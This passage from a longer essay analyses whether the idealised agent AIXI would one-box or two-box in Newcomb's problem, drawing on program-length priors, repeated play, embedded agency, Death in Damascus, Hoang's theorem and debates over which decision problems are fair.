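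Another way is for a program to simulate a box with fixed content and run forever without output if AIXI's action contradicts the forecast. In Hutter's formula, a program that produces no percept for an action adds nothing to that action's expected reward. A full-box program that gives no output if AIXI two-boxes therefore adds 1,000,000 times its weight to one-boxing and nothing to two-boxing. An empty-box program that gives no output if AIXI one-boxes adds 1,000 times its weight to two-boxing and nothing to one-boxing. If the two programs have equal weights, together they affect AIXI's choice exactly as a single action-determined program of that weight would.

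The instruction to fall silent has a fixed length, so a fixed amount of evidence could outweigh the penalty for that length. Defenders of one-boxing add that AIXI's prior includes a simulation of every computable mind. They find it hard to believe that a person can understand that a choice and a forecast are correlated, but that no amount of evidence could lead AIXI to expect the same.

But an observation can favour one program over another only if the two give it different probabilities. The predictor's accuracy concerns the choices that players actually make. If AIXI is certain that the box is empty and takes both boxes, it does what an accurate predictor would have forecast. It can therefore accept the predictor's entire record with $w_3$ close to zero. CDT and EDT agents can likewise agree on all the facts of the problem and still choose differently. If "enough evidence" means whatever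 raises $w_3$ above 0.001, one-boxing follows by definition, but we still do not know which observations would raise it that far.

### The case for not knowing

The remaining answer is that nobody can know AIXI's choice in advance. The programs' weights depend on AIXI's whole history and on the universal machine that runs them, and nobody can build AIXI to find out.

AIXI could understand an English explanation of the rules only if it had earlier experience of English, and the explanation's effect would depend on how reliable such explanations had been. An AIXI with no history would choose by its prior alone, and we could predict its choice no better than chance.

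The 9-bit limit strengthens this answer, because a difference of 10 bits between machines would be small. On one machine, a short instruction might copy AIXI's latest action to any place in a simulated world. On another, the action might enter the simulation only through a robot arm, and a program would need much more code to connect it with the box. Two versions of AIXI with the same history could then make different choices. Leike and Hutter showed that no general theorem makes AIXI's behaviour independent of the machine, which gives no reason to expect the two versions to agree.

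People can predict AIXI quite well in other situations, and a theoretical model would be of little use if nobody could guess what it would do. If AIXI has learned the rules of chess and wants to win, it will beat any human player. It has tested those rules in every game it has seen, so a machine that favours slightly different rules will not mislead it for long. In a single Newcomb game, however, its choice depends on a small difference in length between programs that may agree about everything it has ever observed.

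The agnostics therefore have the better case for a single game. If the machine has no special shortcut from actions to the boxes' contents, and AIXI knows a lot about ordinary objects, two-boxing seems more likely. Premise 3 is true of such versions of AIXI, but it is false of others that also satisfy Hutter's definition, so it does not follow from AIXI's optimality.

### Causation and prediction

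Critics of the case for one-boxing also object that action-determined programs describe causation, not prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the agent acts too late to affect what is in the box. A CDT agent would one-box too if it believed that its action filled the box, since it would then be choosing between a million dollars and a thousand. An AIXI that one-boxed for this reason would have mistaken Newcomb's problem for an easier one.

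The usual reply is that AIXI's programs do not have to represent causes. A program affects AIXI's choice only through the percepts it returns for each action. Two programs with the same outputs are therefore interchangeable, even if a programmer would describe one as a magic box and the other as a predictor at work.

A program can also contain something very like a prediction. In Hutter's set-up, the program reads the action before it writes the percept that reveals what is in the box. It can therefore wait for the action before simulating the predictor's visit, and then simulate an earlier world in which a predictor would have foreseen that action. Within the simulated history, the forecast comes before the choice. Some defenders of one-boxing think this is the right way to imagine a deterministic world. They argue that if someone who went to the shop today had stayed at home, the world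 would have to have been different from the beginning, and a predictor who examined its earlier state would have made a different forecast.

Critics answer that such a program needs extra bits to make the relevant fact available to the predictor while hiding it from AIXI. Defenders respond that the problem already includes an opaque box, so every program has to hide the box's contents. This reduces the number of extra bits but does not eliminate them, because an opaque box hides a banknote from AIXI, whereas such a program has to hide every trace of AIXI's future action in the rest of the world.

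The critics are right about AIXI's reasons. AIXI would one-box because it calculates that its action determines whether the box is full, which is false if the predictor has already left. But premise 3 concerns what AIXI does and how much it gets, and an agent can get the million dollars even if its reason for one-boxing is mistaken.

AIXI would also not discover the mistake from a single game. If it one-boxes, an accurate predictor will have filled the box, just as the action-determined program implied. If it two-boxes because it expects the box to be empty, it finds the box empty. Either way, the result matches what it expected, and it does not see what the other choice would have brought.

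### Playing many rounds

If AIXI played Newcomb's problem repeatedly and tried both choices, it would soon learn to one-box, as even a very simple learning program would.

Suppose that the predictor is always right and that AIXI has reasons of its own to vary its choices. For example, it might be rewarded for always having some money in its house. Sometimes it wants the million to pay for better locks, and sometimes it avoids having that much cash because of burglars. Its choices and the contents of the opaque box then both vary irregularly.

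A fixed-content program has to store the boxes' contents separately, which adds about one bit to its length each round, while an action-determined program can work them out from the actions it receives. If the action-determined program starts out 30 bits longer than the fixed-content one, it will be only 9 bits longer after 21 rounds, and AIXI will one-box the next time a million dollars is at stake.

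The saving in program length is smaller if AIXI's choices follow a pattern. If it strictly alternated between one-boxing and two-boxing, a short fixed-content program with alternately full and empty boxes would fit just as well. An action-determined program also needs a routine that recognises the game, since AIXI may do many other things between rounds. That routine adds to the program's length only once, whereas the evidence for the program grows with every varied round.

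AIXI can use what it has learned in rounds where it does not want the million when it later plays a game where it does, even if the earlier rounds may not count as Newcomb's problem.

An AIXI that always two-boxes never learns whether its action determines what is in the box. It sees an empty box every time, as predicted by both the action-determined program and a program in which the box is always empty. The relative weights of the two programs therefore stay the same even after a million rounds, as they do under the dogmatic priors.

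Would AIXI try one-boxing just to see what happens? Suppose that only these two programs are left and that AIXI has $N$ rounds to go, including the present one, all of which count equally. If the boxes are always empty, one trial costs it 1,000 dollars. If the action-determined program is correct, one-boxing is worth an extra 999,000 dollars now and in every later round. The trial is worthwhile when

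$$999{,}000\,N\,w_3 > 1{,}000\,(1 - w_3).$$

With one round to go, this gives the old threshold of 0.001, so AIXI will make the trial if the action-determined program is at most 9 bits longer. That limit rises by about 10 bits with each thousandfold increase in the number of rounds left, to 19 bits with 1,000 rounds and 29 bits with a million. An AIXI that gives little weight to later rounds, or whose machine makes action-determined programs very long, may never make the trial. It will then earn 1,000 dollars a round indefinitely, an example of Orseau's "good enough effect".

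Trying one-boxing also misleads AIXI if the predictor does not foresee the trial. A predictor that relies on AIXI's past choices will expect it to take both boxes again and will leave the opaque box empty. AIXI then gets nothing, which counts against the action-determined program. AIXI can learn that one-boxing earns more only if the predictor can foresee its experiments as well as its usual choices.

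An agent like Inq, which never stops exploring, would eventually try one-boxing. Leike and Hutter mention optimism as another remedy. An optimistic agent gives special consideration to the more favourable hypotheses among those it takes seriously, so it might one-box because a million dollars would be the better result.

Repeated play can also reward one-boxing for a reason unrelated to Newcomb's problem. If the "predictor" just assumes that the agent will repeat its last choice, one-boxing costs 1,000 dollars in this round and puts a million in the box for the next. A CDT agent that understood this would one-box in every round except the last, because its choice would cause the next forecast. If AIXI one-boxed in such a series, we could therefore infer little about its choice in a single game.

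### Watching other players

To see whether AIXI could learn enough from other people's games, suppose it watches 1,000 people play before its own turn. About half of them one-box, and the predictor is right every time. AIXI's own two boxes stay in full view throughout, and no one touches them.

AIXI would learn a lot about the predictor. A program that treated the forecasts and the choices as unrelated would need up to 1,000 more bits than a program that derived both from the same facts about each player. Such programs would therefore lose almost all their weight, as would programs in which the predictor is usually wrong. If AIXI had the same information about the players as the predictor, it might become equally good at forecasting their choices.

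AIXI would not learn from watching other players' games whether the content of its own box depends on its own action. Other players' choices are percepts, which each program it considers must output, while AIXI's own choice is an input to the program. Two programs could output the same 1,000 games but treat AIXI's turn differently. In one, the predictor has studied AIXI with its usual method and has already settled what is in AIXI's box. In the other, the content matches the choice of whoever is playing, so on AIXI's turn the program uses AIXI's action to set it. Both programs give every observed game the same probability, so watching 1,000 games, or a million, does not change their relative weights.

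The difference in length therefore does not change. Those who expect AIXI to two-box regard the use of AIXI's action as a special clause for a single player, which none of the observed games supports. Those who expect it to one-box can answer that any program needs AIXI's action anyway, to show AIXI reaching for a box, so treating AIXI as one more player might add very little length. Both descriptions are possible, and the choice of machine determines which is shorter. Only games that AIXI plays itself can provide evidence about how its box responds to its action.

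### Predicting an agent that no program can run

This section has so far assumed that the predictor is accurate. But AIXI is incomputable, so a predictor that is a computer program cannot run AIXI to see what it does. Hutter calls AIXI "only asymptotically computable", which means roughly that a program can produce better and better approximations but can never be sure that it has reached the final answer.

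The difficulty does not arise for AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, because a predictor with enough time could run it. AIXI*tl* considers only programs up to length $l$ and gives each a time limit $t$, so its computing time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. With $l = 50$, that is about a quadrillion times $t$, which is still possible in a thought experiment.

No program can correctly forecast what AIXI itself will do after every possible history, because such a program would compute AIXI, which is incomputable. A program can still be right about particular games. For example, one that always prints "two-boxing" is right about every game in which AIXI two-boxes. A more careful predictor could reason about AIXI's formula, as people in the debate do, and look for an argument that $w_3$ is well below or well above 0.001. It would not need to know the exact weight, but it might fail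 if the weight were very close to 0.001.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that such shortcuts are not enough for human players. A person could base the choice on anything, such as whether a forgotten childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. Aaronson argues that to predict the choice reliably, the predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of the person. He favors one-boxing because the person deliberating might be that copy.

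A computable predictor cannot contain a copy of AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable. But unlike Aaronson's player, AIXI would not base its choice on a friend's name unless doing so affected its expected reward. A predictor that can establish which action has the higher expected reward therefore does not need to reproduce the rest of AIXI's computation.

AIXI may also be able to predict the predictor. If the predictor is a program, AIXI's prior includes programs that simulate it. A cautious predictor might examine AIXI's formula for a long but limited time and fill the opaque box only if it becomes certain that AIXI will one-box. To simulate AIXI, it has to simulate AIXI simulating the predictor, and so on until time runs out. An AIXI that has learned how this predictor works can foresee that the predictor will run out of time and leave the box empty. AIXI then takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

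Now suppose AIXI foresees the opposite error, because a flaw in the predictor will make it expect one-boxing. AIXI then takes both boxes and gets 1,001,000 dollars. In both cases, AIXI has worked out the forecast without using its own upcoming action, so it puts nearly all its weight on fixed-content programs. The better AIXI understands a computable predictor's method, the stronger the case for two-boxing becomes, whatever machine defines its prior. A predictor that knows AIXI understands it this well can safely forecast two-boxing.

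## Whether a world with a predictor is covered by the theorem

In Newcomb's problem, AIXI compares programs in which the opaque box is full, empty, or matched to AIXI's action. The box's content does not depend directly on AIXI's policy in any of them, because Hutter's definition of an environment does not allow this. Premise 2 of the argument from optimality is that Newcomb's problem is one of the environments the theorem covers. This can be true only if one of these programs adequately represents the problem.

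### What an environment can depend on

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write the probability that an environment gives to percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$ as

$$\nu(e \mid h, a).$$

The agent's policy $\pi$ does not appear in this expression, so it can affect what happens only through the actions it produces. If two agents have the same history and take the same action, they face the same probabilities, even if one was certain to take that action and the other chose it by tossing a coin.

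This limits what an agent can gain by randomising. Suppose that an agent chooses once between two actions and takes the first with probability $p$. If it can expect a reward of $R_1$ from the first action and $R_2$ from the second, the value of its policy is

$$V(p) = p\,R_1 + (1-p)\,R_2.$$

Since $R_1$ and $R_2$ do not change with $p$, the graph of $V$ is a straight line. A straight line is either level or highest at one end, so the agent can always get the best value without randomising.

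Environments must also be chronological. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states that if two series of actions agree up to some cycle, the percepts up to that cycle must have the same probabilities under both. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes this as the natural constraint that an action has no effect on earlier perceptions.

A predictor that relies only on the agent's past actions fits the definition, because those actions are part of the history. The definition excludes a predictor that has information about the agent that is not in the history, such as the agent's source code.

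*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how learning programs behave in worlds where rewards depend directly on the policy. It gives the everyday example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively that day. Other drivers do not know which it has chosen and treat it the same either way. On careful days, the car will probably have fewer accidents, but its journeys will take slightly longer. If everyone knows that this type of car always drives carefully, however, people will cut in front of it, and its journeys will take much longer. The result of driving carefully today therefore depends on how likely the car was to do so.

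Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) go further in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* by letting the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent would have to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments.

### An agent outside its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, connect these limits with a picture in which the agent stands outside its world. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and presses only the buttons on his controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to images. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Another character, Emmy, is playing real life. She is part of the world she wants to change, and her choice of action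 is a fact about that world. The world may also contain copies of her, or people who know her well enough to predict her. Demski and Garrabrant think AIXI is a good model of Alexei, but not of Emmy.

Hutter, who proposed AIXI, makes the same criticism of it with Wyeth in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate. AIXI learns from its percepts but assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

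Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent choosing between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, it cannot use conditional probabilities to work out what would happen if it took the five, because that would require dividing by zero. AIXI never has this problem because it stands outside the world and treats its action as an input, to which it assigns no probability.

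The simplifying assumption that the environment responds only to the agent's actions is harmless in many cases. Everitt, Leike and Hutter consider it accurate for chess and video games. But Newcomb's predictor responds to the policy itself. In Hutter's original set-up, where agent and environment compute on private tapes, the predictor would have to read AIXI's tape.

Genewein and colleagues extend AIXI's optimality to every physically realisable environment that a Turing machine can simulate. A program can simulate a psychologist, her notes and her boxes, but it does not receive AIXI's policy as an input, so it must either contain her forecast from the start or work it out from AIXI's action. Neither is hard to program for a single game, but both leave out how her forecast would have changed if AIXI's policy had been different.

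Demski and Garrabrant explain that AIXI's predictions will be nearly as good as those of any computable predictor, even if the real world is not among its hypotheses. The optimality results for its actions, however, assume that the real world is among those hypotheses. AIXI might therefore predict its percepts in a Newcomb game very well without any guarantee that it chooses well.

### Two translations of one predictor

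Write $W(e \mid a, \pi)$ for the probability of percept $e$ when an agent with policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in a Newcomb game with an accurate predictor. To turn this policy-dependent environment into an ordinary one, we have to replace $\pi$ with something that depends on the action at most. There are two natural ways to do so:

$$\nu_{\text{fixed}}(e \mid a) = W(e \mid a, \text{AIXI's policy})$$

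$$\nu_{\text{determined}}(e \mid a) = W(e \mid a, \text{the policy that always takes } a)$$

In the fixed-content translation, the box contains whatever the predictor put there after studying AIXI, regardless of which action the program receives. In the action-determined translation, the box contains whatever the predictor would have put there for an agent certain to take the action the program receives.

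| What AIXI does | Its reward in both translations | Reward for the other choice if the content is fixed | Reward for the other choice if the action determines the content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-boxing | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| One-boxing | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Whatever AIXI does, it receives the same reward in both translations. The translations differ only in the reward for the choice that AIXI does not make. Two-boxing is optimal in the fixed-content translation, whether the box is full or empty, and one-boxing is optimal in the action-determined translation.

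No history of AIXI's own games can contradict either translation. Varied play over many rounds reduces the weight of fixed-content programs, but some of them will always fit the history. AIXI's learning relies on a theorem, stated by Meulemans and colleagues, that for any policy, the agent's predictions converge to the truth along the history that this policy produces. The theorem does not cover what would have followed from other actions.

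Everitt and colleagues arrive at the same two environments from a causal model. Their model has a hidden state $s$, which in Newcomb's problem is the content of the opaque box. This state is correlated with the agent's action because the predictor is good at its job. An agent outside its world needs a probability $P_a(e)$ of each percept for each action, and the model offers two candidates:

$$P_a(e) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s) \qquad \text{or} \qquad P_a(e) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a).$$

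CDT uses the left-hand formula and EDT the right-hand one. In the paper's worked example, the box is equally likely to be full or empty before the agent acts. If the predictor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, CDT's formula gives 500,000 dollars for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing, while EDT's gives 990,000 and 11,000. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the problem "cannot be properly formalized" for an agent outside its world until somebody specifies $P_a$, since it is unclear which choice would be right.

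*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) reaches a similar result using game theory. It shows that two reasoners, Fearful, who one-boxes, and Realist, who two-boxes, break down the joint probability of choice and forecast in different ways, and that Newcomb's scenario can match either breakdown but not both. The paper treats this as a resolution of the paradox. That seems premature, because someone choosing between the boxes still needs to know which breakdown to use.

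### Choosing between the translations

There is a good argument that the fixed-content translation describes the real environment. If an engineer cut the cable between AIXI and its robot arm after the predictor had left, and sent the arm the opposite command, the content of the box would not change. If an environment is supposed to specify what follows when a different action comes in from outside, this experiment seems to show that the fixed-content translation is correct.

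Defenders of one-boxing can reply that the predictor forecast AIXI's own decision, and that the engineer's command in the experiment overrode that decision. If AIXI had been the kind of agent that decides differently, the forecast would have been different too.

An example from Demski and Garrabrant supports this reply. An applicant for a job as a security guard has to convince an interviewer, who is an excellent judge of character, that she will not steal. If she steals once, on a random impulse that nobody could have foreseen, she may well profit from it. But if stealing is her habit, the interviewer will notice and not hire her. Experimenting with random thefts would therefore mislead her about the results of a policy of theft.

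The two sides can agree about what happens to AIXI, to a sabotaged AIXI and to agents with other policies, but they disagree about which of these facts should count as the result of "the other action". Hutter's definition requires one result for each action, but it does not specify how to find that result when a predictor is involved. CDT and its critics disagree about how to find it, so the optimality theorem cannot settle their dispute.

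The choice of translation also affects the rest of the argument from optimality. If AIXI two-boxes and gets 1,000 dollars, no agent could have done better in the fixed-content translation. In the action-determined translation, an agent that one-boxes does better, so premise 4 is false. Premise 2 is true in both translations, but the argument requires both that AIXI fails and that other agents cannot do better, and neither translation makes both true.

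### When both boxes are transparent

In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. The predictor puts the million in the box only if it expects the agent to leave the 1,000 dollars behind after seeing the million.

The action-determined translation is impossible here. Suppose one agent would one-box on seeing the million and another would two-box. An accurate predictor shows the first agent a full box and the second an empty one. But the two agents have not yet acted differently when they look at the box, so a chronological environment must give both the same probability of seeing the million, and so cannot match the predictor. The predictor only has to know the agents' policies, so no information has to travel back in time.

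The fixed-content translation can still be used, and under it AIXI should two-box. Whether AIXI sees the million dollars or an empty box, it gets 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes, so a predictor that understands this leaves the box empty.

AIXI would one-box after seeing the million only if it gave enough weight to programs in which reaching for both boxes makes the banknotes vanish, say, or stops the program from producing percepts. Such programs would need about a thousandth of the weight of the ordinary ones. But in these programs the choice itself triggers the loss, whereas a predictor makes its forecast before the choice.

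EDT recommends two-boxing here too, because once the agent has seen what is in the box, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Everitt and colleagues also consider a version in which the agent can choose whether to look. Their evidential agents refuse, since they would two-box after looking and an accurate predictor would foresee this. Their causal agent is indifferent, because it takes both boxes either way. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class came to agree that their reasoning also supported one-boxing when both boxes were transparent, so their reason for one-boxing was not the one EDT gives.

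Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor cannot reveal an accurate forecast to an agent that responds to forecasts in certain ways. If the content of the box has to match what the agent does after seeing it, there are four cases.

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Content that makes the forecast correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-boxing | One-boxing | Full |
| One-boxing | Two-boxing | Full or empty |
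| Two-boxing | One-boxing | None |
| Two-boxing | Two-boxing | Empty |

An agent that one-boxes whether or not it sees the million can only find the box full. An agent that two-boxes on seeing the million and one-boxes on seeing nothing would make every forecast wrong, so an accurate predictor cannot set up the game for it. These differences depend on what an agent would do in situations that may never arise. An ordinary environment cannot represent them, because it receives only the actions the agent actually takes.

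### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper made another dilemma famous in the 1970s. A woman in Damascus meets Death, who will come for her tomorrow. Death's appointment book names a city, and she will die if she is there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, but Death is good at predicting where she will be. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains the difficulty. As soon as she thinks it better to flee, she has good evidence that the appointment is in Aleppo, which is a reason to stay. If she decides to stay, she has good evidence that it is in Damascus, which is a reason to flee.

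*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a CDT agent that keeps changing its mind in this way. It expects to stay in Damascus, concludes that Death will be there, and prefers Aleppo. It then expects to go to Aleppo and prefers Damascus. AIXI would not keep switching, because it does not predict its own action. It would give each city some probability of being in Death's appointment book and go to the less likely one, where it would die if Death had predicted this correctly.

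Suppose now that the woman can toss a coin, and that Death knows her probabilities but not how the coin will land. She goes to Damascus with probability $p$. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, Death also goes to Damascus with probability $p$. She survives if the two end up in different cities, which has the probability

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

| Probability of going to Damascus | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
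| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of survival | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |

Tossing a fair coin is the only optimal policy, and it saves her half the time. No ordinary environment yields these values, because her chance of survival would have to be a straight-line function of her probability of staying, and a straight line that is 0 at both ends is 0 everywhere. The action-determined translation gives 0 for every policy. It puts Death in whichever city she goes to, so tossing a coin appears as hopeless as staying put. A fixed-content translation with Death equally likely to be in either city gives the right value for the coin, but it wrongly gives an agent that always stays the same 50 per cent chance of survival.

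Why does the action-determined translation not fail in the same way for Newcomb's problem? Suppose that the predictor there also knows only the agent's probability $p$ of one-boxing, and fills the box with that probability. The agent finds the million with probability $p$, whatever it does, and collects the extra 1,000 dollars with probability $1-p$. Its expected reward is

$$V(p) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p),$$

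which is a straight line and agrees with the action-determined translation for every $p$. This works because the million depends only on the forecast and the 1,000 dollars only on the action. In Damascus, survival depends on whether forecast and action differ, which produces the term $p(1-p)$. Newcomb's problem would also lose its straight line if the predictor left the box empty for every agent that might randomise.

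The translation fails only if Death cannot foresee how the coin will land. If Death can, the woman dies whatever she does, and the action-determined translation is correct. Bell and colleagues note that the usual version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, also fits an ordinary environment. They think it is more realistic for a predictor of computer programs to forecast the probability of each action, because a program's choices can look random even though anyone who has read its code knows how likely each one is.

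One could try to repair the translation by adding a third action, tossing a coin to choose the city. If the coin belongs to the environment, AIXI can learn that this action leads to survival half the time and that the other two never do, which would be enough for it to choose well. But this helps only if the world contains a coin that Death cannot predict. The environment would still give the wrong value to an agent that randomised privately between the two cities.

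### Hoang's theorem

Hoang proves that in some problems, no way of making decisions can be relied on to pick an option with the highest expected reward according to the agent's own beliefs. His proof divides the agent into a part that forms beliefs by the laws of probability, including beliefs about what the agent will do, and a part that makes the decision. He assumes that the agent gives every option a nonzero probability, because otherwise it could not calculate the expected reward of each.

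According to the theorem, there is a problem with $n$ options in which every such agent has a probability of at least $1 - 1/n$ of making a bad decision. The proof uses the game with $n$ boxes, in which the predictor puts the only prize in the first box that the agent has a probability of at most $1/n$ of choosing. Such a box exists because the agent's probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot all be greater than $1/n$. The agent knows which box it is, so choosing any other box would be a bad decision.

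Suppose there are four boxes and the agent's probabilities of choosing them are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The predictor puts the prize in the third box, so the agent has an 80 per cent chance of choosing an empty one. The deciding part cannot simply act on the believing part's conclusion that the prize is in the third box, because if the agent expected itself to do that, its probability of choosing that box would be higher and the prize would be in another box. Hoang adds that the result changes very little if the agent is only nearly certain of how the predictor works.

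An agent can still choose rationally in this game. It can give each of the four boxes a probability of 0.25, which wins the prize a quarter of the time. No policy does better, so an agent that follows this one has done everything it could, even though three quarters of its choices are bad under Hoang's definition. Hoang himself concludes that a decision method may often pick the option with the highest expected reward but cannot always do so.

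The theorem does not carry over to Newcomb's problem either. An agent that faces a nearly omniscient predictor can be almost certain that it will one-box and still judge, by its own beliefs, that one-boxing is the better choice.

Hoang explains that AIXI escapes the theorem because of policy-independence, which he writes as a condition on the expected reward $R$ of an action $X$:

$$E[R \mid X,\ P(X) = p] = E[R \mid X,\ P(X) = q] \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q.$$

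The game with $n$ boxes violates this equation. The first box contains the prize if the agent is very unlikely to open it, and is empty if the agent is very likely to open it. With two boxes, the chance of winning is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. This chance peaks at $p = 0.5$, so no ordinary environment can match it, just as none can match the chance of survival in Damascus.

AIXI escapes the theorem only because its framework excludes the game. Hoang reports the objection that this makes the framework unrealistic, since in the real world other agents can study AIXI and use what they learn. If someone who could predict AIXI's choice set up the boxes and AIXI didn't randomise, the prize would always be in a box that AIXI left closed. After many rounds, AIXI would probably put most of its weight on a simple program in which every box it opens is empty. That program would also predict no prize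 for choosing at random, although random choice would in fact win once in every $n$ rounds on average.

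## When two agents face the same problem

Premise 4 of the argument from optimality is that no agent can do better than AIXI in Newcomb's problem. To check this, we have to give AIXI and a rival the same problem and compare what they earn. But "the same problem" can mean either the same boxes with the same contents or the same predictor, who examines each player separately and may fill the box for one but not the other.

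The ambiguity also occurs outside decision theory. Two people who apply to the same bank for a mortgage face the same lending rules, but the bank may offer one of them a worse rate because of missed payments. Whether they had the same choice depends on whether we mean the rules or the offers.

### Changing the player before or after the forecast

The readings correspond to different times at which a rival could replace AIXI. If another program replaces AIXI after the predictor has left, it finds whatever the predictor put in the opaque box for AIXI, as in the fixed-content translation. If the replacement happens earlier, the predictor examines the new program and makes a new forecast.

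Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, make a similar point about an agent that plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A programmer who can change one of the players after the copying should make it defect, because the change won't affect the other player's move and defecting gains a point whatever that move is. But a programmer who writes the agent before the copying should make it cooperate, because both players will run the same code and would each get 1 point instead of 2 if they defected.

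There are also intermediate cases, in which changing the player changes the forecast only some of the time. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) measures a decision theory by the average utility that agents would get if someone set their decision theory to it. Let $f_1$ be the probability that the opaque box is full for an agent whose theory tells it to one-box, and $f_2$ the probability for an agent whose theory tells it to two-box. One-boxing then earns more when

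$$1{,}000{,}000\,f_1 > 1{,}000{,}000\,f_2 + 1{,}000,$$

or $f_1 - f_2 > 0.001$. If the theory completely determines the forecast, the difference is 1 and one-boxers earn 999,000 dollars more. If it has no effect on the forecast, the difference is 0 and two-boxers earn 1,000 dollars more.

How much the theory influences the forecast matters here, and a forecast can be accurate without any such influence. Suppose the predictor looks only at players' home towns, and nearly everyone from one town one-boxes while nearly everyone from another two-boxes. The forecasts will be accurate, and the one-boxers will be richer on average. But a player from the one-boxing town who switched to two-boxing would still find the opaque box full and would get an extra 1,000 dollars.

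### Three players and three set-ups

Suppose, as in premise 3, that AIXI two-boxes. AIXI, a program that always one-boxes and a program that always two-boxes each play in three set-ups. In the first, the opaque box is empty for everyone. In the second, a predictor who never errs examines each player before they play. In the third, the opaque box contains a million dollars unless the player is AIXI.

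| Player | Box empty for everyone | Predictor examines each player | Million for anyone but AIXI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always one-boxes | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Always two-boxes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

AIXI gets the same amount in all three set-ups, so its winnings do not show which one it is in. The claim that nobody can earn more than 1,000 dollars is true only when the box is empty for everyone. The limit then exists because the boxes hold no more money, and it has nothing to do with AIXI's optimality. A program that ignores all its percepts and always takes both boxes does just as well.

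If the predictor examines each player, the one-boxing program earns a thousand times as much as AIXI.

Bayes-optimality compares AIXI with every policy, including "always one-box". Someone might exclude that policy from the comparison of earnings on the grounds that a program with only one possible output doesn't choose anything and so is not a rival agent. They should then also exclude it from the theorem, which would make the theorem weaker than premise 1. Soares and Fallenstein raise a related question when they ask how complex a decision procedure must be before we call it an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would qualify. They ask because it is unclear what it would mean for such a thing to have chosen differently.

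### Fair problems

We learn little about how well AIXI makes decisions from a rule that pays anyone but AIXI, because someone could write the same kind of rule against any agent. Defenders of CDT often make a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, saying that it rewards irrational people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to this complaint in *Functional Decision Theory* and propose an alternative to CDT and EDT. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) one-boxes because it asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results, including the effect on anyone who has predicted that output.

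Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward bad decision theories. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a terrible rule, but it does very well if a predictor rewards agents that follow it and punishes all others.

They informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. This definition excludes a mind reader who pays people for following EDT or for what they would do in some other problem. It allows Newcomb's predictor, because she responds only to whether the agent will one-box, not to how it decides.

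Under the part of the definition about behaviour, a problem is fair only if two agents that would make the same choices in it get the same reward. We can test this with AIXI and the program that always two-boxes. When the predictor examines each player, both get 1,000 dollars, even though AIXI considers every computable environment and the program considers nothing. Under the rule that pays anyone but AIXI, they make the same choice but their rewards differ by a million dollars, so that set-up is unfair.

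A defender of AIXI could reply that AIXI's formula determines its action, so punishing the action amounts to punishing the formula. But the same could be said of any deterministic agent, including those that get the million dollars. The predictor would also pay it to any version of AIXI that one-boxes, so she does not penalize an agent just for being AIXI.

The defender can make a better reply by appealing to the requirement of accurate beliefs. None of AIXI's hypotheses is a policy-dependent environment, so if Newcomb's problem is one, AIXI cannot have accurate beliefs about it, and the problem may be unfair to AIXI in that respect. This might excuse AIXI's result, but it does not support premise 4, because the one-boxing program still gets a million dollars.

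### Disagreement about the measure

Schwarz, a two-boxer, doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this notion of fairness is neutral. The post includes parts of his critical referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He points out that a defender of CDT can define fairness in a way that makes Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on the opaque box's contents, which the agent cannot control. A defender of EDT can count an outcome as depending on an act whenever the act is evidence for it, and by that standard EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz allows that there may be a reading on which FDT agents earn more in the long run in many fair problems, but he considers that reading "tailored to FDT".

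Schwarz also argues that the ranking depends on what we compare. If both boxes are transparent and two agents see the same contents, the one that takes both boxes gets 1,000 dollars more. If we instead ask which agent an engineer should build to earn the most over its lifetime, it matters which agents get to see the million at all. Schwarz thinks this is a reasonable question, but notes that an engineer should not build an FDT agent if someone is waiting to punish agents for using FDT.

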